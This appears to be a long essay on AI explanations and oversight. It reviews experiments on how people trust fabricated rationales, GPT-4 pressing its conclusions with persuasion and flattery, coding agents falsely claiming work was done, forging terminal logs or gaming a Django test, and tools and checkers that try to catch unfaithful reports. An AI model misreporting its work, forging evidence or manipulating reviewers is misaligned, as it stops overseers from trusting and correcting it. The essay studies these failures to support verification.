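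People trusted all the styles about equally when they rated the suggestions one at a time, with average scores close to 4 out of 5. When they ranked suggestions side by side, they put those with false explanations below those with ordinary ones, but above those that gave no reasons and only mentioned careful thought.

The experiment shows that people did not mark down invented reasons when they had nothing to compare them with, which is how chatbots usually present answers. The rankings don't show that people could recognise faithful reasons. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary explanations reflected the model's reasoning, and they acknowledge that this may be wrong. People may have ranked the false explanations lower because they contained irrelevant material, which participants gave as one reason for distrusting a response. Participants also had nothing at stake and only reported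 their trust.

Reported trust can differ from what people do. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), 80 people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had finished first or last. They then saw an AI system's predictions, which the researchers had fixed to be right half the time, and could change their answers. Half of them also saw "bogus explanations", which the researchers made by picking a random line of the lyrics and having ChatGPT explain the prediction as if that line had influenced it most.

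People who saw a bogus explanation were less likely to follow the AI and more critical of its performance, but they reported trusting it more. Their behavior counts against the idea that any fluent explanation persuades people. Some of the explanations mentioned things the system supposedly had no information about, such as the singer's delivery, so an attentive reader could have noticed the mismatch. But the group that saw explanations had also been more accurate before seeing any AI output, at 70% compared with 63%, so it may have had better reason to keep its own answers. Only 31 people completed the main trust questionnaire, so the finding about trust is uncertain.

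Readers' impressions of a reasoning trace can give some indication of whether the answer is right. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, people judged answers more accurately when they found the trace unhelpful (66.7%) than when they found it helpful (55.8%). The published figures imply that about 56% of the answers were wrong when people found the trace unhelpful, compared with about 45% when they found it helpful. Finding a trace unhelpful was therefore a slight sign that the answer was wrong, but not a sign that the trace was unfaithful.

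People may also think they understand something when they don't, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people think they know how a zip or a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites an experiment by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood an AI system after reading its explanations but predicted its decisions in new cases poorly. In Hong and Roth's study, people who predicted GPT-4's answers showed a similar gap between confidence and accuracy.

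### High ratings without better decisions

AI systems read explanations too, and their approval can be just as uninformative. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) starts with a method for generating explanations that had scored between 4 and 5 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. The explanations described forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use. In five experiments, two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, took the place of human readers.

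In one experiment, the models estimated how far off each forecast was. They got 41.7% right with the data alone and 39.2% with both the data and an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations didn't improve accuracy in any of the five experiments. When the researchers fed the forecaster unusual inputs that made its predictions unreliable, the explanations made the models worse at detecting the unreliable predictions.

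These explanations mostly restated in prose the data that the models already had, so they could add little. The last result is more worrying, because a good description of an unusual input should make that input easier to spot. It also matters for automated research review, where AI reviewers that see only the manuscript can't tell whether an experiment took place. But the result comes from two language models, both old by late 2026, and people might react differently.

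### When a rationale replaces a check

The best experimental evidence on substitution comes from a contest for ideas to improve health equity, run by MIT Solve. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) had 228 people screen 48 entries, making 3,002 decisions. Of these people, 72 were experts and 156 were screeners from the wider community (Harvard Business School AI Institute, *The Future of Decision-Making*). Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

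People who saw a rationale followed the AI more often than those who saw only its recommendation, but they didn't make better decisions. In an earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), the rationale made people 12 percentage points more likely to follow the recommendation on subjective criteria, such as the quality of an idea, but had no significant effect on objective ones.

In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, Wright (2026) quotes a stronger conclusion from the research, that rationales suppressed "productive overrides" by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A productive override is when a person correctly rejects a bad recommendation. People were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject an idea, so they turned down more ideas that an independent panel of experts would have advanced.

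The conclusions about decision quality are inconsistent, however. In the 2025 paper, both kinds of AI help beat screening by people alone. In the research that Wright quotes, only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. These appear to be analyses of the same experiment, so the result on quality is less secure than the finding that rationales increased agreement. Decisions were also judged against the experts' opinion, since nobody could yet know which ideas would succeed.

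It is harder to establish whether people read the explanation instead of checking the recommendation. The earlier version used mouse tracking to measure how closely people examined the AI's output. Those who engaged more deeply with its objective reasons for failing an entry overrode it more often, particularly when they had a rationale. So a rationale may help someone who is already examining a recommendation closely. But people chose how closely to look, and those who looked most closely may have been more sceptical from the start.

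The pattern fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. Screeners can compare an objective reason for rejection with the entry itself, but they have nothing so definite to look up for a judgement about quality. The rationale made the most difference for those quality judgements.

A reviewer who has no way to check should sometimes conclude that they can't tell, and AI advice seems to make people less willing to do this. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. With AI available, people almost never declined. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without AI, but were almost twice as confident.

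Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people decline to answer more often, though still far less often than when they had no AI. These experiments tested advice in general, not explanations, and used only questions where the advice was wrong, so they don't show how AI affects accuracy overall. But they suggest that some approvals come from people who would otherwise have admitted they didn't know.

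### Asking the system to defend its answer

Many people check a chatbot's answer by questioning the chatbot. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group consultants who did this with GPT-4. They had to analyse a fictional company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. Researchers including Kate Kellogg of MIT reviewed all 4,339 of their prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

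When consultants asked for clarification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 tended to repeat its conclusion with more statistics. If they pressed further, it kept the conclusion and added apologies, flattery and assurances about its effort and transparency. After still more questions, it used a wider mix of appeals to logic, its credibility and its rapport with the user. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant hadn't provided any financial data.

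The consultants were trying to validate the system's answer, but each attempt produced another explanation from the same system. A long series of questions and detailed replies might look like thorough oversight to anyone reading the conversation afterwards. Steven Randazzo, one of the researchers, recalls pharmaceutical executives who assumed that having people in the process had dealt with the risk.

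Walsh's account shows that GPT-4 responded with persuasion when consultants tried to validate its answers, but not how often this changed their minds. GPT-4 is also a very old model now. Other chatbots often do the opposite and back down when they were right, which is why the SWE-chat researchers checked each admission against the logs. Whether a chatbot defends its answer or apologises for it is therefore not good evidence of whether the answer was right.

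### What AI researchers take from reasoning traces

Researchers who study AI also rely on explanations that they haven't verified. The survey of 1,000 papers by Barez and colleagues is the main attempt to measure how often. The papers dated from April 2024 to June 2025, and GPT-4o sorted them into five levels:

| Use of reasoning traces | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| No claim about interpretability, or only a passing mention | 63.1% (two levels) |
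| Presents traces to people as explanations, but no central claim depends on them | 15.2% |
| The method depends on traces reflecting the model's computation | 18.6% |
| A claim about safety or deployment depends on it | 3.1% |

The last two rows make up the 21.7% of papers whose central claims depend on faithful traces, such as papers that diagnose a model's errors by reading its traces. The share was higher for autonomous robots and vehicles (14 of 37 papers) and similar for law and finance (3 of 13), though 13 papers are too few to say much. The share did not decline over the period, even though evidence against the faithfulness of traces had been available since 2023.

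The survey gave GPT-4o only excerpts of each paper, up to 12,000 characters, which included the abstract, the start of the introduction and sentences that used words like "interpretability". GPT-4o may therefore have missed a test of faithfulness described elsewhere in the paper. A paper that relied on traces without using any of those words was automatically assigned to the lowest level. These errors push the estimate in opposite directions, so the true share could be higher or lower than 21.7%.

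The survey also can't show that the papers' conclusions are false. A trace may be faithful enough for the task, and some of the papers may have had other evidence for their claims. But a false trace could mislead an investigation. Barez and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign, while the trace reports no obstacles ahead. Engineers who trusted the trace would look for a failure to detect the cyclist, when the fault was in the classification.

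### Is reading a sensible first filter?

One reply to the argument is that reading takes little effort, so reviewers can use it to decide which reports to check properly, even if it doesn't catch everything. Explanations can help. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trust between parties, with and without a language model's explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29% and confidence by 25%.

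Reading would have to be a much better filter than chance to make up for fewer checks. In the invented example, suppose that reviewers have time for 200 checks and spend them on the reports that look most doubtful. They still catch 10% of the other wrong reports by reading. To miss only 150, as they did with 500 random checks, they would need 150 of the 200 doubtful reports, or 75%, to be wrong. Random selection would give them only 60, because 30% of all reports are wrong. The unhelpful traces in Palod's experiment were a far weaker signal, since 56% of the answers in that group were wrong, compared with 50% overall.

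A reader may catch far more mistakes when they are visible in the text, as when an explanation contradicts itself. But a report of "Done" for code in the wrong repository contains no such clue. A team that checks the work only when a report looks suspicious will keep missing errors like this. Also checking the work behind a few random reports would at least help the team estimate how many it misses.

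### Do experts and engineers behave differently?

Most people in these experiments had no training in AI, and some evidence suggests that knowledge helps. When Kim and colleagues interviewed people about ChatGPT, many, especially those who knew little about language models, thought its answers included somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached them. One participant who knew more called this idea "provably false". Physicians also seemed to resist wrong explanations better than people without medical training, although their accuracy was lower to begin with and so had less room to fall.

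Subject expertise may not be enough. In the early version of the screening study, experts and non-experts showed the same effects. Even peralice, who was looking for cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, first blamed the automatic grader because the model's explanations seemed so reasonable.

Professionals also have more at stake than people in an online experiment, but this helps only if their incentives favour accuracy. Marcoccia's participants relied on AI less when they earned money for being right. Chan's loan officers were more likely to skip the explanation when they earned money from repaid loans, perhaps because they cared less about whether the system was biased.

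A better reply is that engineers also run the code, which often exposes a false report. Developers in the SWE-chat study challenged the agent's account when they noticed that a server still crashed or a pull request still showed conflicts. The argument is therefore much weaker for ordinary programming, where people have evidence that doesn't depend on the explanation.

A persuasive explanation keeps more of its influence when a mistake in it has no immediate consequences. An agent's fix can work even if the agent gave the wrong reason for the fault. A research result may take days to reproduce, if the necessary files still exist. When an AI system describes a feature inside another model or explains why that model behaved well, a false account doesn't make a program crash. Someone has to design a test for it, and may see no reason to if the account already makes sense.

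Few studies have examined AI developers directly. The experiments used students, online participants, contest screeners and consultants, and the survey by Barez and colleagues examined what researchers wrote, not how they worked. The SWE-chat logs show developers catching mistakes, but can't show how much more those developers would have checked without a confident report. A company could measure this by planting errors in agents' work, giving some engineers the agent's report and others only the code and logs, and recording who opened the logs and how many errors they found.

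## Which checks work without trusting the explanation?

Some checks use evidence other than the explanation: records of the work, a new run of it, the system's response to a deliberate change, or the system's activations. Training models to explain themselves faithfully, or showing readers arguments on both sides, may improve explanations, but readers still have only text to judge. The checks below take more effort than reading an explanation. AI systems can run most of them, but then someone has to decide whether to believe the system that ran the check.

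### Comparing a report with the records

Yang and colleagues found unfaithful claims in 37% of coding agents' work reports. They also built FaithDetector, a program to find such claims automatically. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives the agent's report and the record of the session up to that point, but nothing from afterwards.

1. It splits the report into claims that the record could support or contradict, such as "the page has infinite scroll".
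2. It looks for evidence about each claim in the record, guided by the kinds of error the researchers had found in other reports. For a test result, for example, it considers whether the test covered the version the agent delivered.
3. It labels each claim faithful or unfaithful, and quotes the evidence for its decision.

The researchers tried it on 2,356 claims from 409 reports that they had already labelled by hand. For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and records and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims. FaithDetector found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. The simple request found 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. These percentages imply the following counts:

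| | Unfaithful claims found | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 |

In one report, an agent said it had built a list with infinite scroll, but the code loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. FaithDetector caught the false claim, which the simple request missed. One of FaithDetector's false alarms concerned a file that an installation command normally creates. The file was missing before the command ran and the command succeeded, but FaithDetector required separate confirmation that the file existed.

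Both methods used the same model, so the improvement must come from how the model checked the claims. Yang and colleagues didn't test whether the list of error types was responsible, and going through the claims one by one might have been enough. They also left out claims that the record couldn't settle, so the results apply only to well-documented work. They recommend using FaithDetector to support human review, not to replace it, and warn that agents trained against it might learn to evade it.

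Better records would make this check easier. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) proposes that coding tools tie each status claim to a command trace, a diff (a list of the exact lines that changed) or a check of the system's current state. "The tests pass" would come with the test command and its full output, and "the new version is live" with a query to the live service. In one incident from the paper, a developer had told an agent not to modify existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway, then falsely claimed that it had reverted the change and that the diff was empty. If the tool had displayed the diff, the developer would have seen the change.

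The agent must not be able to write these records. Of the 547 safety failures that Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed from public issue trackers, 53 involved fabricated evidence, such as fake terminal logs. They studied only failures, so the count doesn't show how often agents forge evidence, but it does show that they do so in ordinary use. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a valid digital signature shows who produced a record and that nobody has altered it, but not that the record is complete or true. For example, a signed copy of filtered output could leave out the errors.

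Ordinary software can do some of the checking. In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), a model that reports a finding must give the location of its evidence, and the system rejects findings without a usable location. Simple code then checks facts such as whether the agent called a tool, what order events happened in, or whether a file exists. A language model judges only the claims that the code can't settle.

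### Running the work again

To check whether a result holds up, a person or an agent can repeat the test or experiment on a clean machine, using only the delivered files. Even a complete record of the first run can't show whether a second would give the same result. Software teams can automate this check for every code change, but repeating a research project can take days of computing, and the necessary files may not exist. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, found that 83% of AI research systems release their code but only 38% release execution traces and random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. Without the seed, repeating an honestly reported experiment may give a slightly different result.

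Shen and colleagues used their auditing tool to rerun the 96 agent-written projects that had enough files to audit. Only 33 reproduced their reported numbers, but a failed rerun often had a practical cause. In one project, the file that should have contained a trained model was a web page, so the tool could run only the last stage. This gave a score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, and the tool correctly classed the project as blocked rather than false. A simplified rerun can also produce a false accusation. To save computing time, Codex ran a reduced version of another experiment and concluded that nobody could verify the reported improvement, but a full rerun gave exactly the reported score.

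In 8 of the 33 projects whose numbers could be reproduced, the code didn't do what the paper described. The tool caught 7 of these by reading the code. It judged both the code and the numbers correctly in 71% of projects, compared with 35% for Codex using the same underlying model. But judging by its published scores, it raised false alarms about the code in 16 of the 68 projects where the code was fine, so a person would still need to review its findings.

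A rerun can also repeat a test that checks the wrong thing. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output back before displaying it, and a "flush" command releases it immediately. In Django, one such command did nothing. A Qwen coding model left the command broken and instead made the program flush after every write. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text, and then checked whether a flush had happened at any point. The test passed because the writes had caused one.

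When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes just before giving the command, the failure was obvious. The patch also crashed with some outputs that had worked before. Rerunning the official test would have missed both problems. A useful precaution is to remove the action that a test is supposed to check and see whether the test fails. Gao found that even with a correct repair, the official test could pass without the flush command, because Python flushed the output when it cleaned up afterwards.

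Sometimes the test doesn't run at all. In another of Gao's cases, an agent's edit broke a function that the test program needed in order to start. Neither of the two requested test suites produced a result, but the agent reported that it had fixed the problem.

### Changing the named cause

When there is no log to check an explanation of a model's output against, a tester can still change the stated cause and predict what should happen to the output. HyVE, an agent that Khan and colleagues built to study circuits, writes down its prediction and the result that would refute it before running an experiment. Removing this testing stage made HyVE 1 to 14 percentage points less accurate at identifying what a network did, depending on which language model the agent used.

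The same idea works as a routine for anyone who can run the model:

1. Write the explanation as a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.
2. Prepare inputs that change only the named cause.
3. Prepare control inputs that change something the explanation treats as irrelevant, by a similar amount.
4. Set a pass mark for both groups before running anything.
5. Run every version several times, keep all the outputs, and compare the results with the pass mark.

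The invented model's explanation was that it flagged pull requests for touching authentication code, but it really flagged those over 400 lines. To check the explanation, a tester picks 20 long requests that touch authentication code and replaces that code with the same number of lines of unrelated code. For the controls, the tester only renames some variables. The explanation passes if the flag disappears from at least 16 of the 20 changed requests and stays on at least 18 of the 20 controls. The model still flags all 20 changed requests, so the explanation fails.

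Keeping the length the same was essential, though the tester didn't have to suspect that length was the real cause. If the tester had just deleted the authentication code, many of the requests might have dropped below 400 lines and lost their flags, and the false explanation could have passed the test.

Setting the pass mark beforehand stops the tester from deciding afterwards that 9 out of 20 is good enough. Even a clear pass shows only that the named cause matters, and the explanation may still omit other important causes. A failure can also mislead. For example, if a model flags any request that is long or contains authentication code, it will still flag a long request after the tester removes the code, even though an explanation that named the code was partly right. Changing both causes together, and then each one separately, would reveal that both matter.

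Backup routes inside a network can cause the same problem. Barez and colleagues also warn that an edited reasoning trace may be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's answer may change because the text is strange and not because the edited step mattered. Control edits help separate these possibilities. Interventions on activations also need access to the model's internals, and the more detailed methods are hard to scale.

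Agents can run these experiments, but Claude Code often skipped them when it had no fixed procedure to follow, so someone has to make sure agents run them. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers, who can then tell a tested explanation from one whose test crashed.

### Detecting unfaithful traces from activations

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) introduces VERITAS, a method that is meant to detect unfaithful reasoning traces without changing anything. It uses a tool called the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation into the words that activation makes a model more likely to produce.

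VERITAS starts with pairs of traces, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful, that answer the same question. It runs each trace through a model and records how the activations differ at each layer and at each stage of the trace. The lens then identifies words associated with the faithful traces, such as "text", "provided" and "assess". For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations match these words, where they match, and how the match changes over the trace. A simple classifier uses these measurements to label the trace.

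Across five datasets, VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 with Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with Llama-3.1-8B, with individual results from 0.62 to 0.88. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful traces and the share of unfaithful traces that the method labels correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. If VERITAS labeled 75% of each kind correctly and 300 of 1,000 traces were unfaithful, it would catch 225 of them, miss 75 and wrongly flag 175 faithful traces, so 44% of its alarms would be false. VERITAS could help people choose which traces to investigate, but it isn't accurate enough to approve or reject a trace.

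The results also depend on the labels. VERITAS got its best scores on the one dataset whose labels came from the hint test, but a reader who knows the hint can look for an acknowledgement in the text. The language models that VERITAS outperformed on this dataset were small and old, and a stronger one might do much better. Experts labeled the traces in the other four datasets as faithful or unfaithful. Their agreement was high, but they could still be wrong about the computation behind a trace.

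A bigger problem is that most of the activations didn't come from the models that wrote the traces. Wang and colleagues fed traces by models such as GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash through the two small models and recorded the small models' activations. For those traces, VERITAS can detect how a small model responds to the text, but not what happened inside the model that wrote it. The results therefore don't yet show that activations reveal an influence that the model that wrote a trace left out. Testing that would require recording that model's own activations and getting the labels from interventions.

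### Does an AI-run check just produce another report?

When an AI system runs one of these checks, someone still has to trust its verdict. FaithDetector's reasons for calling a claim false are themselves an explanation, and they could be persuasive but wrong. Adding a second AI checker to review the first produces another report that could have the same problem.

The chain can end when a person looks at the raw output. FaithDetector quotes its evidence, so a reviewer can open the log and check that the quotation is there and supports the verdict. A random sample is enough, but it must include claims that FaithDetector passed, because those contain the errors it missed. In the researchers' test, about 3.3% of passed claims were unfaithful, so a reviewer who checked 60 of them would find two on average. If a random sample of 60 contained no errors, the error rate would probably be below 5%,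 because a 5% rate would leave only a 4.6% chance of finding none. The reviewer has to search the rest of the log too, since FaithDetector may have missed a relevant passage.

A check also helps more when the checker's mistakes are independent of the explainer's, so using the same model for both is risky. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. If a model accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers, that would mean accepting about 37% to 68% of its own.

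Agents that check their own work show a similar weakness. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), ten agents almost always tested their work before finishing. When a test flagged an error, the error was real 93% of the time. But many wrong results passed the tests, and the agents fixed only about half of the errors they correctly found.

However, a model can catch some of its own mistakes if it gets new evidence. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a checker can focus on one claim, look up a source or repeat a calculation, even if the same model did the original work. The checker can still miss mistakes in claims that it never examines or that the available evidence can't settle.

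The evidence on using a different model as a checker is mixed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. According to *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), earlier research found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. But *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as checkers of agents' work, and found that their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

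These results don't necessarily conflict. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the overlap also counts errors that just one checker made. The second study is closer to how people would use a checker, so a second model is probably worth having. But one of those checkers' main mistakes was treating partial evidence as proof that a requirement had been met. Coding agents often make the same mistake when they report unfinished work as complete, so a checker may repeat it in the cases where catching it matters.

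Reading a checker's activations instead of its answers doesn't make its mistakes independent of another checker's. When Gorbett and colleagues did this, the share of false claims that two models both accepted fell from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because each model became more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as before.

They also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The tester asks both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. Suppose both models accept the false claim in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test reveals those 6 errors but misses the other 4, where both models consistently give the wrong answer. It can therefore prove that a pair of checkers is unreliable, but not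 that it is reliable.

Ordinary software often provides a more independent check than a second model does. A program that compares the code version on a server with the version the agent says it deployed doesn't share a language model's tendency to accept a confident summary. The program may have bugs, but a person can read it and test it on known cases.

Neither condition holds for many explanations of a model's internals. A natural language autoencoder starts from copies of the model it describes, and another language model judges its claims. A person can't read the raw activation to see whether the description is right. Researchers can still test a description that predicts behaviour, for instance by changing the activation or making a test more realistic. But none of these checks can settle a claim that a model believed something in one past conversation if that belief wouldn't have changed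 anything it did.
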